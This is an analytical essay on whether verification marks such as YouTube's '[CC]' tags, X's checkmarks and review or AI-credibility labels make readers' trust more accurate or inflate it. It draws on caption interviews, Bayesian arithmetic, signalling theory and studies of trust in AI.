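# Verification marks on crowd-produced labels and AI annotations: do they calibrate trust or inflate it?

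## What verification marks are, and what it means for trust to be calibrated

A verification mark is a visible sign beside online content that may lead readers to conclude that somebody has confirmed something about it. Examples include the blue check next to a social media account, an "AI-generated" tag on a picture, a citation under a chatbot's answer and a line stating that an expert has reviewed a text. Marks matter most when readers cannot easily check the content themselves.

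A deaf viewer searching YouTube for a tutorial might find two that look equally useful. Both have captions, but only one has "[CC]", for closed captions, in its title, where the creator typed it by hand. YouTube's search filter does not help her choose, because it shows whether a video has captions but not whether they are good. *An Exploration of Captioning Practices and Challenges of Individual Content Creators* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this complaint from deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. She might pick the tagged video. Some caption errors would be obvious to her, such as the automatic caption, reproduced in the same paper, that turned a threat to "punch you in the face" into "Take describes fractionally touch". But if the speaker says "fifty" and the caption shows "fifteen", the sentence still makes sense, and only the speech, which she cannot hear, would reveal the error.

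She preferred one video to the other because of a four-character tag. Whether she was right to do so depends on how often tagged videos have accurate captions, which she can't easily find out. The same problem arises wherever people rely on a mark instead of checking for themselves. We need to know whether the mark raises their confidence and whether marked items are right often enough to justify the increase.

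### Labels, annotations and the four kinds of mark

A crowd-produced label is a caption, tag, identification, rating or note that ordinary users or volunteers supply. Examples include a birdwatcher's identification of the species in a stranger's photograph, a customer's review of a kettle, and the notes on problematic tweets that Twitter's Birdwatch programme collected from its members. An AI annotation is the same kind of text written by an AI model, such as a speech-recognition caption, a description of a photograph for blind readers, or a fact-check note drafted by a language model.

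Many captions are partly automatic and partly human-made. Li and colleagues asked 62 YouTube creators to rate their preference for captioning methods on a five-point scale. Automatic captions that the creator then corrects scored 3.5, almost the same as captions the creator makes alone (3.56) and far above uncorrected automatic captions (1.92). Viewers don't see how much the creator corrected.

Marks on such content fall into four kinds, according to what a reader can conclude from them.

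An identity badge confirms who the author is. Twitter's blue check used to distinguish the real actor or journalist from other accounts with the same name. This helped readers spot impostors but did not show that a particular post was true, since a genuine professor can get a date wrong. On X, as Twitter is now called, anyone who pays for a subscription can have the check. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, object that X changed the badge's meaning but kept its appearance. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for this. EU law does not oblige platforms to verify their users, as the Polish regulator UKE notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025); X's offence was to suggest that it had verified users when it had not. X has since changed the wording from "verified"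 to "premium", according to BSS/AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). It is still contesting the fine in court, with the support of the US government, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The same problem can arise with any mark, because its worth depends on the procedure behind it and readers see only the mark.

An origin label describes how someone made the content. The words "auto-generated" in a video's caption menu are an origin label, and University of Colorado Boulder's *Identifying Automated vs Human-Edited Captions* advises staff to look for them, along with indirect signs of human editing such as speakers' names and correct punctuation. A more elaborate version is the provenance record, a cryptographically signed history of who made or edited a picture and when. Origin doesn't establish accuracy, since an unedited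 photograph can illustrate a false claim and a machine's caption can be right in every word. Readers find it hard to separate the two. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) found that people trusted pictures less when the record was incomplete or invalid, and so sometimes disbelieved honest ones. The "[CC]" tag is a loose, unofficial origin label. It suggests that the creator took charge of the captions, and viewers infer care from that.

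A review mark, such as "verified by an expert" or a second volunteer's confirmation of a species, is about whether an item was checked. The reader can conclude at most that somebody approved the item, but not who approved it, how long they spent or what they compared it with. A reviewer who reads captions with the sound off will catch an error that reads oddly, such as "fractionally touch", but miss one that reads normally, such as "fifteen". Approval without real checking is nominal review, and it leaves the same mark as a careful review.

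An evidence mark points to support for the content. A citation gives the reader a source to check, but whether that source exists and supports the sentence is uncertain until someone opens it. A confidence figure of 87% means little for a single item and can be tested only over many items. Researchers have tried marking doubtful words in automatic captions by font size, colour or underlining, though Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that video platforms had not fully adopted any of these methods. One viewer they interviewed wanted a confidence figure for captions so that she could filter out videos below a minimum. Unlike a badge, such a figure can differ from one marked item to the next.

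### Three things that studies measure as trust

Some researchers measure trust by asking people how confident they are, and others by recording whether people choose the content, share it or follow its advice. Researchers could also observe whether people still check the content. The caption interviews contain an example of each. One viewer said that manual tags made her trust a video to be accessible, viewers tended to choose tagged videos, and another viewer opened every video to test its captions unless the title mentioned "[CC]".

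*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a decision or action. But Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions.

The trust people report can differ from how they behave. An older survey, *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), describes an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance raised users' reported trust, but their behaviour towards the system did not match it. People can also follow advice in which they have only moderate confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants saw hard multiple-choice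 questions together with answers from language models that were right about half the time. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. Following the model was the better choice for people without specialist knowledge, even though that rate looks like heavy overtrust. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time.

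Similarly, the deaf viewer's choice of the tagged video is sensible if she can expect better captions from it than from the untagged one, so the choice alone doesn't prove that she overrates them. Checking should also be considered separately because a reader who overrates a mark will still find some of the errors if she keeps checking, but if she stops, she can no longer discover that the mark misled her.

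### Calibration, inflation and discrimination

The idea of calibrating trust comes from research on industrial operators, who had to decide when to rely on automated systems. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) credits the term to the researchers Lee and See. Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. For verification marks, trust should match the accuracy given the mark, which is the share of marked items that are correct.

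Suppose 100 videos have "[CC]" in the title and 60 of them have captions accurate enough to follow, so the accuracy given the mark is 60%. If a viewer would estimate the chance of good captions at 40% without the tag and 60% with it, the tag has raised her confidence and she is calibrated. If the tag raises her estimate to 80%, her trust is inflated by 20 percentage points. If her estimate was already 80% before she saw any tag, she is overconfident, but the tag didn't cause this. Showing that a mark inflates trust therefore requires comparing viewers' confidence in the same content with and without the mark, and comparing their confidence when the mark is present with the actual accuracy.

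Neither comparison shows whether she can pick out the 40 bad videos. That ability is called discrimination, which means trusting right items more than wrong ones, whatever the overall level of trust. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe the extreme case, in which someone assigns 60% confidence to every answer and 60% of the answers are right. That person is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

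The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one right item and one wrong item at random; the AUC is the probability that the right one received the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Here are four imaginary viewers of the same 100 videos:

| Viewer | Confidence in the captions | Average confidence | Excess over 60% accuracy | AUC |
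|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every video | 60% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B | 80% for every video | 80% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| C | 90% for 50 videos, of which 45 are good; 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are good | 60% | 0 points | 0.81 |
| D | 95% and 65% for the same two groups | 80% | 20 points | 0.81 |

A mark that turns viewer A into viewer B raises her average trust without helping her tell good captions from bad ones. Viewer C is no more trusting than A, but if she watches the 50 videos she prefers, 90% of them will have good captions. Viewer D is as overconfident as B on average, but would pick the same 50 videos as C.

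Neither C nor D can have got this skill from the tag, because it is identical on all 100 videos. They must have used something else, such as the punctuation. A uniform tag can help viewers choose between tagged and untagged videos, provided that the tagged ones are captioned better.

Steyvers and colleagues observed something close to the step from A to B. In their second set of experiments, 179 people judged how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. The answers came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with only the phrase. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase, so the extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Length is not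 a verification mark and these models are now old, but the experiment shows that a feature of presentation can change confidence on its own.

Weak discrimination also makes well-calibrated confidence figures less useful in practice. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and gives well-calibrated confidence figures, which separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71. A user who wanted to cut the errors to 5% by ignoring low-confidence answers would have to discard 52% of the correct ones.

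The expected calibration error, a common published score, doesn't show whether people trust too much or too little. It groups judgments by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A viewer who gave every video 40% would score exactly as badly as viewer B, even though she doubts too much rather than too little.

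A match between confidence and accuracy can also be luck. Benk and Sokol summarise an account on which trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This is why experimenters typically vary how trustworthy a system is and check whether reliance changes with it. If the share of good captions fell to 30% and viewer A still said 60%, her earlier accuracy was luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly describes calibration as a process that corrects trust over repeated encounters. This correction needs feedback, and a deaf viewer gets it from garbled captions but gets hardly any from captions that are fluent but wrong.

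Benk and Sokol object, more basically, that calibration presupposes a known right answer and that researchers now apply the concept to many decisions that have none. This objection has limited force for captions, where the soundtrack settles most disputes, and for species identifications, where a specialist usually can. It is much stronger for a restaurant rating or a note on a contested political claim. Even with captions, somebody has to decide what counts as right, and any accuracy figure for marked content depends on such decisions. For example, some of the viewers whom Li and colleagues interviewed complained of captions that had "[Joke]" in place of the joke. Such a caption is not false, but it doesn't help a viewer who wants to know why their friends are laughing.

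### What each kind of study can show

Interviews with thirteen YouTube viewers can show why those viewers look for a tag, but not how common the habit is or how much the tag changes anyone's confidence. Randomised experiments can measure a mark's effect on confidence by showing different people the same content with and without it. However, the experimenters generally choose the content, so the share of correct items in an experiment is a poor guide to the share on a working platform. To measure that share, researchers have to collect marked items from the platform and check them, for example by playing tagged videos with the sound on and counting caption errors. These checks don't measure whether people believe the marked items.

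A finding of inflated trust therefore usually combines an experiment that measures how much confidence a mark produces with a separate study that measures how accurate marked content is on a platform. The combination is reliable only to the extent that the two studies cover similar content.

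## How much confidence a mark can justify: probability and incentives

### The accuracy of marked and unmarked items

How far a reader should trust a marked item depends on how many items were good in the first place, and on how often good and bad items carry the mark. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these quantities:

accuracy given the mark = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

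Suppose p is the share of all items that are good, h is the share of good items that carry the mark, and f is the share of bad items that carry it. Then p·h is the share of all items that are both good and marked, and (1 − p)·f is the share that are bad and marked. The share of marked items that are good is therefore p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 captioned videos, 600 are readable, meaning that a deaf viewer could follow them from the captions. Creators have typed "[CC]" in the titles of 300 readable videos and 20 unreadable ones. Then p is 0.6, h is 300/600 or 0.5, and f is 20/400 or 0.05. The formula gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), so 94% of the tagged videos are readable, which matches the direct count of 300 out of 320.

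For unmarked items, the shares that carry the mark give way to the shares that lack it:

accuracy without the mark = p·(1 − h) / (p·(1 − h) + (1 − p)·(1 − f))

In the example, 300 readable and 380 unreadable videos have no tag, so 44% of untagged videos are readable. A viewer who ignored tags would give every video a 60% chance of being readable. A viewer who used them could raise that by 34 points to 94% for tagged videos and should lower it by 16 points to 44% for untagged ones. The average across the 320 tagged and 680 untagged videos is still 60%, because tags sort the videos without improving any captions. A viewer who trusts tagged videos more but leaves untagged ones at 60% is therefore overconfident about the untagged ones. Experiments on spillover look for this kind of error.

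The calculation is quicker in odds. Readable videos outnumber unreadable ones by 3 to 2, and a tag multiplies those odds by h/f, which is 10, to give 15 to 1. If good and bad items are equally likely to carry a mark, h/f is 1 and the mark justifies no extra confidence, however official it looks. A mark can have a high ratio but be too rare to help much. One viewer told Li and colleagues that fewer than 1% of videos had hand-typed caption tags. If only 15 readable videos and one unreadable one had tags, 94% of tagged videos would still be readable, but the viewer would seldom find one on the subject she wanted.

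Now suppose careless creators notice that tagged videos attract viewers, so they copy the tag without fixing their captions. The number of unreadable videos with the tag rises from 20 to 160.

| | Tag on 20 unreadable videos | Tag on 160 unreadable videos |
|---|---|---|
| h/f | 10 | 1.25 |
| Tagged videos that are readable | 94% | 65% |
| Untagged videos that are readable | 44% | 56% |
| AUC for a viewer who prefers tagged videos | 0.73 | 0.55 |

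The captions haven't changed, but a viewer who still believes the 94% figure is now overconfident by 29 points. If she learns of the copying and lowers her estimate to 65%, she is calibrated again, but she can still pick out good captions only slightly better than by guessing. Conscientious creators also lose, because a well-informed viewer now gives their captions a 65% chance of being good.

### What a reviewer adds to AI annotations

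The same arithmetic applies to review marks. Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 descriptions of photographs and 900 are right. A reviewer approves all 900, along with half of the 100 wrong ones. About 95% of the 950 approved descriptions are right, so the error rate has fallen from 10% to about 5%. If the reviewer had approved everything, it would have stayed at 10%.

If the publisher deletes the 50 rejected descriptions, readers get a more accurate collection. If the rejected descriptions stay online without the mark, the collection is as inaccurate as before, but readers who know about the review can avoid the rejected ones.

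A reader who takes the mark to mean 99% accuracy is assuming a very careful reviewer. If 90% of the descriptions are correct before review, the reviewer must catch ten of every eleven errors and pass every correct description to reach 99%. Only measurement can show how many errors actual reviewers catch.

The AI's accuracy before review matters too. If only half its descriptions were right, the reviewer who catches half the errors would raise accuracy to 67%. Readers who learned to trust a mark on one kind of content can therefore misjudge it on another, even if the reviewers work equally hard on both. Readers' prior expectations also matter. Someone who expects 70% accuracy from unreviewed AI text and 90% from marked text would be right about the AI in this example, which is 90% accurate, even if the reviewer approved everything.

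### Why a mark must be harder for poor producers to get

Anyone who gains from a mark has a reason to acquire it, so the ratio h/f can stay high only if the mark is harder to get, or less worth having, for poor producers than for good ones. Spence (1973) worked out this condition in *Job Market Signaling* for employers who cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring.

In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education adds nothing to anyone's productivity, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y in money, time and effort, and cost the others only y/2. The employer pays 2 to everyone who has at least a certain level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises any worker's wage by 1. If y* is above 1, the less productive workers don't get the education, because it would cost them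 more than they gained. The more productive workers get it as long as y* is below 2, because it costs them only y*/2. With a requirement of 1.5, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive proves correct.

If the requirement is too low, everyone meets it. Suppose half of the workers are in each group, and the employer pays 1.5, the average productivity, to those with the credential and 1 to those without it. The credential then raises a worker's pay by 0.5, so everyone will get it if it costs the less productive workers less than that. The credential now conveys no information, but a worker who dropped it would lose money. In the same way, everyone can keep using a mark long after it has stopped distinguishing good items from bad ones.

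In *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, Judith Donath of the MIT Media Lab applied a related theory from biology to online communities. She distinguishes assessment signals, which a sender cannot produce without having the quality they indicate, from conventional signals, which depend only on custom. A stag needs strength to carry big horns, but anyone can wear a T-shirt that says "Gold's Gym Powerlifter". If many weak people wear the shirt, it stops being evidence of strength.

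A conventional signal can survive some cheating, and penalties help limit that cheating. Donath (2007) points out in *Signals in Social Supernets* that anyone can buy a siren for their car, but society punishes people who use one to speed through traffic. Somebody has to catch the cheats, though, and checking takes effort and can be risky. Challenging the wearer of the T-shirt to a fight would test the shirt's claim, but the challenger could get hurt if the claim is true.

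A costly signal also proves only that its sender could meet the cost. In Donath's example, an expensive car shows that its owner is rich but not that he is attractive. Similarly, the checkmark that X sells to subscribers is good evidence only that somebody paid for a subscription.

Most verification marks are conventional, and people can misapply them without meaning to deceive. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, asked 15 creators to act as a magazine editor, upload three images each and fill in a form about the use of AI in making them. One creator selected "audio cleanup" for all three still images. Three creators linked to a chat record for an image whose instructions supplied none, and each link belonged to a different task. The creators had little to gain from these errors. Therefore, f includes carelessness as well as fraud, and penalties for lying do less to reduce carelessness.

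### Whether a hand-typed tag qualifies

Any creator can type "[CC]" in a few seconds, so the tag is a conventional signal by Donath's definition. Good captions take much longer. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that amateurs need six to eight times a video's length to caption it, which is at least an hour for a ten-minute video. But a creator can type the tag without doing that work, so the effort captioning requires does not prevent false tags.

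Even so, viewers have some reason to infer care from the "[CC]" tag. Someone who has never thought about deaf viewers is unlikely to think of typing it, and as long as few people search for the tag, a careless creator gains almost nothing by adding it.

More recent theory allows for honest signals that cost nothing to send, although many biologists used to hold that honesty required a cost. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, separate the cost an honest sender pays from the way a sender's payoff would change if it exaggerated. In their model, honesty depends on the second and not the first, so an honest signal can be free or even benefit the sender directly. A tag that takes seconds to type can therefore be reliable if creators with bad captions would gain nothing from using it or would lose by it. We cannot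 tell from the model whether YouTube creators are in that position.

Some creators may have reason to signal honestly. A creator with regular subscribers has a reputation to lose, unlike the people Spence was writing about, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. But viewers can punish only the errors they notice, so the threat of complaints gives creators more reason to remove garbled text than to check numbers against the soundtrack.

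The tag is also better evidence that a creator cares about deaf viewers than that the captions are accurate. Spence notes that a characteristic can be informative for only some jobs, because the money and effort needed to acquire it may vary with one ability but not another. A creator who cares a great deal about deaf viewers may still spell poorly or wrongly assume that YouTube's automatic captions are good enough to advertise.

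### How marks lose their value

On this account, the tag works partly because it is obscure. Once it brings in viewers, careless creators have a reason to copy it. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, set out the condition for a "human-made" label. The label stays informative as long as

cost of a false claim > price premium for the label > cost of honest proof

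Suppose buyers pay $20 extra for work labelled as human-made. Proving it costs an honest artist $5, while a false claim costs a cheat an average of $50 in fines and lost reputation. Only honest artists will use the label. If better imitation makes cheats harder to catch, and the expected cost of a false claim falls to $15, cheats will use it too. McGurk and Khachaturov expect the incentive to cheat to grow, because a flood of AI content would raise the premium and better imitation would lower the cost of faking. They take some comfort that AI-made goods cannot carry the label without contradicting it. That seems weak protection, because a buyer who cannot tell how an object was made cannot see the contradiction.

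Their argument is theoretical and includes no data on labels. The best measurements of this kind of decay come from job applications on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. A cover letter is not a verification mark, but employers couldn't see applicants' ability, so they judged it by a visible sign of effort, how closely the letter was tailored to the job.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs there. Before language models were widely used, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted completion. In their simulation of the earlier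 market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

In April 2023 the platform itself made tailoring easy by giving workers on certain membership plans a button that wrote a tailored letter. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks then fell by 52%. It fell for letters written with and without the tool, much as the conscientious creators in the caption example lost credibility when others copied their tag. The tool may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier.

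As employers adapted, the correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs, rose by 22%. Experienced employers also discounted tailored letters more than inexperienced employers did. Cui and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the pool of applicants may have helped them notice the change. These employers had money at stake and could see how their hires turned out, whereas viewers who rely on captions rarely get such clear feedback.

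Even fully justified scepticism cannot restore the information that an inflated mark has lost. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models a market in which sellers can pay to inflate their star ratings and buyers know it. As a simple numerical example, suppose that half of 1,000 sellers are good. With honest ratings, 100 sellers would have 5.0 stars, 90 of them good, and another 100 would have 4.9 stars, 80 of them good. The other 800, including 330 good ones, would have lower ratings. The platform then offers a large bonus to five-star sellers, and nine in ten of the rest, good and bad alike, buy a five-star rating. Now 910 sellers have five stars and 459 of them are good, so the credibility of five stars has dropped from 90% to about 50%, the average for all sellers. A 4.9 rating is still 80% reliable, which makes it better evidence than a perfect score, but only ten sellers still have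 one. Buyers can correctly discount five stars to 50%, but they cannot tell which of the 910 sellers earned them.

Nguyen assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating find it equally easy to cheat. If good sellers found it easier, a bought rating would be some evidence of quality, as in Spence's model. The result also depends on the platform rewarding the rating itself, for example with a better position in search results. Without such a reward, distrust would weaken the incentive to cheat, because a rating that nobody believes brings in few customers. Similarly, viewers' scepticism would give uploaders less reason to copy the "[CC]" tag, but if YouTube ranked tagged videos higher, uploaders would still benefit from copying it even after viewers had stopped believing it.

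### When many readers see the same AI verdict

The discussion so far has assumed that each reader judges alone. On social media, people also see what earlier readers thought, and those readers may have relied on the same mark. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* for AI credibility indicators, which label news stories as true or false.

In their model, a story is equally likely to be true or false, and users judge it one after another. Each user has her own impression, which is right with probability q, and sees an AI verdict that is right with probability α. She also sees earlier users' decisions but not their impressions. Impressions are independent of one another and of the AI's errors. Users know q and α and combine all the evidence by Bayes' rule. A verdict of "true" is a mark with h = α and f = 1 − α.

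Suppose a user's own impression of a story is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. The odds that an impression is right are about 2.3 to 1, and the odds that the AI is right are about 5.7 to 1. If the AI calls a story true and the first user thinks it false, she divides 5.7 by 2.3 and gets odds of about 2.4 to 1 that it is true, so she will side with the AI whatever her own impression. The second user realises this, learns nothing from her judgment and sides with the AI too, as does everyone after him. Lu and colleagues show that this happens whenever the AI is at least as accurate as a single user's impression.

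If ten users have endorsed the story, an outsider who mistakes their agreement for ten independent judgments will calculate odds of nearly 4,800 to 1 that it is true. The only real evidence is the AI verdict, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1.

When the AI is less accurate than the users, early users follow their own impressions and can overturn its answer. If users' impressions are right 70% of the time, the crowd settles on the right answer in 89% of cases where the AI was right and 62% of cases where it was wrong. Everyone follows the more accurate AI, so these figures become 100% and 0%. The crowd therefore can't correct the remaining errors of an indicator that is accurate enough for everyone to follow.

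People follow an AI when they believe it is accurate, but whether that helps them depends on its actual accuracy. Lu and colleagues simulated an AI that was right 55% of the time. Crowds that treated it as weak evidence reached the right answer in about 77% of cases. Crowds that thought it more accurate than their own impressions were right in only 55%, which is worse than having no AI. By the paper's formula, a crowd that undervalues an AI with 90% accuracy is still right 86% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that overtrusting a weak AI is more harmful than undertrusting a strong one.

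That conclusion depends on readers having fairly good judgment of their own. The simulations assume that they are right 70% of the time, but in the experiment that Lu and colleagues used to calibrate the model, participants' unaided impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time. With that number in the same formula, undertrust does more harm than overtrust. Undervaluing an AI that is right 90% of the time leaves the crowd right only 65% of the time, while overtrusting an AI barely better than chance lowers the crowd's accuracy by a point or two. Overtrust can still leave people worse off than having no AI, whereas undertrust only wastes good information. But that waste can be the larger loss for readers who can hardly judge the content themselves, which is roughly the position of a deaf viewer reading fluent captions.

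The participants in that experiment mostly trusted the AI too little. They judged news stories in groups of eleven, with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Their own impressions were so poor that perfectly informed participants would have given one AI verdict as much weight as about 18 impressions. The average participant gave it about half the weight of her own impression. Roughly a fifth gave it at least equal weight, which in the model is enough to make a user follow the AI whatever she thinks. This is one experiment with 40 news stories, so the proportions may not carry over to other platforms.

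### What the models take for granted about readers

To arrive at 94%, a viewer who sees "[CC]" needs at least a rough idea of p and of the ratio h/f, and YouTube shows her neither. Spence's employers start with beliefs that may be wrong and correct them by watching how their recruits perform, while Nguyen's buyers understand the sellers' incentives from the start. Real readers may have only a vague idea of who applies a mark and what that person checked. If they formed that idea when the mark was reliable, they may not notice that the mark has become less reliable.

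The formula also works only if readers connect the mark with the right quality. For an origin label, h/f may be high for the claim that a person wrote a caption but low for the claim that the caption is accurate. A reader who uses the first value to judge accuracy will be overconfident even if every label is applied honestly. Bayesian readers also update when a mark is missing, but real readers may not notice its absence, or may treat it as a warning when most good items were never marked.

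Finally, the cascade model keeps a reader's own impression separate from the AI verdict, but a reader who sees a mark first may look less closely or see what she expects. The calibration data suggest such an effect. The AI verdict carried as much weight as about six other users' judgments when participants saw it before forming an impression, compared with three or four when they saw it afterwards.

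## What viewers say about marks: the YouTube caption interviews and other reader studies

The calculations above assume that readers have some idea of what a mark is worth. Interviews can show where that idea comes from, because people can explain what they take a mark to mean and how they respond to it. Li and colleagues give the fullest account for a crowd-produced label in their study of YouTube captions. They interviewed 13 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, analysed 189 videos in which creators talked about captioning, and surveyed 62 creators.

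### Why viewers looked for "[CC]"

Nine of the 13 viewers had been deaf from birth, and all but one watched YouTube every day or nearly every day. They usually found videos through the search filter for captioned videos or among YouTube's recommendations. The filter checks only that captions exist, and seven viewers said caption quality varied. One of them, a 36-year-old man (P5), called most captions "crappy".

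P5 therefore began searching for videos whose creators had typed a caption tag in the title or description. He took the tag as a sign that the creator "considers video captions more seriously". P8, an 18-year-old woman deaf from birth, also took a tag to mean that the creator was aware of captions, and said "it makes me trust the content is accessible". Both viewers inferred the creator's attitude from the tag, and expected good captions because of that attitude.

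The tag is only the creator's own declaration about a video, and neither YouTube nor any outside reviewer checks it. It is not a mark on volunteers' captions, and viewers cannot tell from it whether the creator, a volunteer, a captioning company or software wrote the text.

The tag was also hard to search for. Creators wrote it as "[CC]", "cc", "[Captioned]", "WithCaption" or "#WithCaption", so a search for one form missed the others. P5 estimated that tagged videos made up fewer than 1% of the total, but Li and colleagues did not count them.

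P13, a 50-year-old viewer, said she tested captions by opening each video, switching them on and watching until she knew whether she could follow. When the title had "[CC]", she relied on the tag and skipped the test. Skipping it probably does her little harm if the captions are garbled, because she will notice soon after she starts watching. If they are fluent but wrong, the test would not have helped her anyway.

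Viewers' reading habits make fluent errors even harder to notice. Eight of the 13 said punctuation mattered more to them than spelling or grammar, because they could guess a misspelled word from its context. Readers who correct text this way get through bad captions quickly, but they have no reason to correct a sentence that already makes sense. Some viewers also read the speaker's lips. One man said he relied heavily on lip-reading, but complained that video game streamers often show their faces in a small window or at an angle that hides the mouth.

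Li and colleagues conclude that hand-typed tags can make viewers more confident in captions. They do not report how many of the 13 interviewees relied on tags. They also did not compare the captions of tagged and untagged videos, so the interviews cannot show whether P8's trust was justified.

### How creators approved captions

The 189 videos can't be used to estimate how accurate YouTube's captions were either. Li and colleagues collected them by July 2020 with search terms such as "#NoMoreCraptions", the name of a campaign that the deaf YouTuber Rikki Poynter started in 2016. The videos are about captioning, so they record what creators said about their methods and problems.

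The survey gives a better view of how much care creators took. All 62 respondents had captioned videos, and some probably found the survey through the comments on the captioning videos, where Li and colleagues first advertised it. Of the 62, 34 had fewer than 1,000 subscribers, none had more than a million, and only four considered video-making their main occupation. As a group, they probably took captions more seriously than the average YouTube creator.

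Many of them used volunteer captions. At the time, YouTube let viewers write captions for other people's videos and submit them to the creator for approval. Volunteers received a credit in the video's description as their reward. The paper gives two figures for how many respondents used the service, 46.8% in one place and 56% in another, and does not explain the difference. The higher figure may include people who had stopped using it.

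Fewer than one in seven of these users checked the captions step by step before approving them. Most published them without a thorough check because they had little time. The number of users is uncertain, either 29 (46.8% of the 62 respondents) or about 35 (56%), but in both cases at most four people checked step by step.

This group was more interested in captions than most, but its review was nominal. Some of the problems that got through were easy to see. Creators complained about volunteers who inserted advertisements, jokes, commentary and racist remarks. One published caption described "odd noises" and then added "please help me i've become obsessed with these nerds". A creator who had read that caption would presumably have removed it. Mistakes that can be caught only by listening to the soundtrack were even more likely to get through.

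The approval left no separate mark on the video, but a viewer who knew the procedure could reasonably, and usually wrongly, have inferred from publication that the creator had read the captions.

### What happens to creators whose captions are bad

Whether creators use a self-declared tag honestly depends partly on what they stand to lose by misusing it. One creator's story suggests that reputation can matter. She had uploaded more than 100 videos before she learned that deaf viewers needed captions. She wanted to call her channel "fully inclusive", but she expected criticism if her older videos had no captions. Before making the claim, she spent a month captioning them and uploaded nothing new.

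Most creators face weaker pressure. Ten of the 13 viewers had left comments about missing or poor captions, but they later tried other methods or gave up. P11's comments disappeared among thousands of others. Another viewer stopped asking after people accused her of wasting the creator's time. Sending a private message often required a new account on another platform, and three viewers said the effort and loss of privacy led them to choose a different video. Only 9.7% of the creators had learned from viewers' requests that they should caption their videos. A creator with a misleading tag might lose some deaf viewers without learning why.

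Advertising money gives creators a reason to remove offensive words from captions, but they can do that without correcting other errors. One creator reported that YouTube had marked his video as unsuitable for advertisers. He later found that the automatic captions contained racist words he had never spoken, and he stopped using automatic captions. Some creators also replaced swear words they had spoken with "[Swear Word]", which annoyed viewers who wanted to know what everyone else could hear.

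### The end of volunteer captions on YouTube

YouTube once promoted volunteer captioning to creators as a way to reach a global audience, and said in its post *Hello world* that the feature took only seconds to switch on. In the same post, a volunteer who translated videos into Thai said the work also improved his English. That is a good motive, but it suggests that a volunteer may still be learning the language he translates from.

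YouTube closed the service on all channels after 28 September 2020. Its notice, reproduced in Data Horde's *The Impact of YouTube Removing Community-Contributed Closed Captions*, explained that the feature was rarely used and had problems with spam and abuse. The announcement quoted by The Next Web (2020) also mentions "low quality submissions". Spam got through even though creators or other volunteers reviewed the captions. According to 9to5Google, YouTube also published volunteer captions automatically, without waiting for the creator, once enough other volunteers had reviewed them.

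YouTube's usage figures are far lower than the survey's. Less than 0.001% of channels had published volunteer captions in the previous month, and such captions appeared on less than 0.2% of watch time, according to The Limping Chicken's *deaf news youtube to scrap community captions feature* (2020). Both sets of figures can be right, because YouTube counted all channels over one month, while Li and colleagues asked people who already captioned their videos whether they used the service. The survey's finding about approval therefore describes a small group of creators and a service that no longer exists. It is still useful because many other approval steps work the same way, with a busy person receiving a finished text that they can publish with one click.

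### Captions as a sign of care on TikTok

Viewers on TikTok draw much the same inference as P8, but from the captions themselves. Many creators embed captions in the picture, often with their own colours and layout, so viewers can see the effort. McDonnell, Eagle and colleagues (2024), in *Caption It in an Accessible Way That Is Also Enjoyable*, interviewed nine people who need captions to use the app. One said that when a video has no captions, she concludes that "this person doesn't care about us". Another said her time was valuable and she gave it as a reward to creators who had spent theirs making a video accessible.

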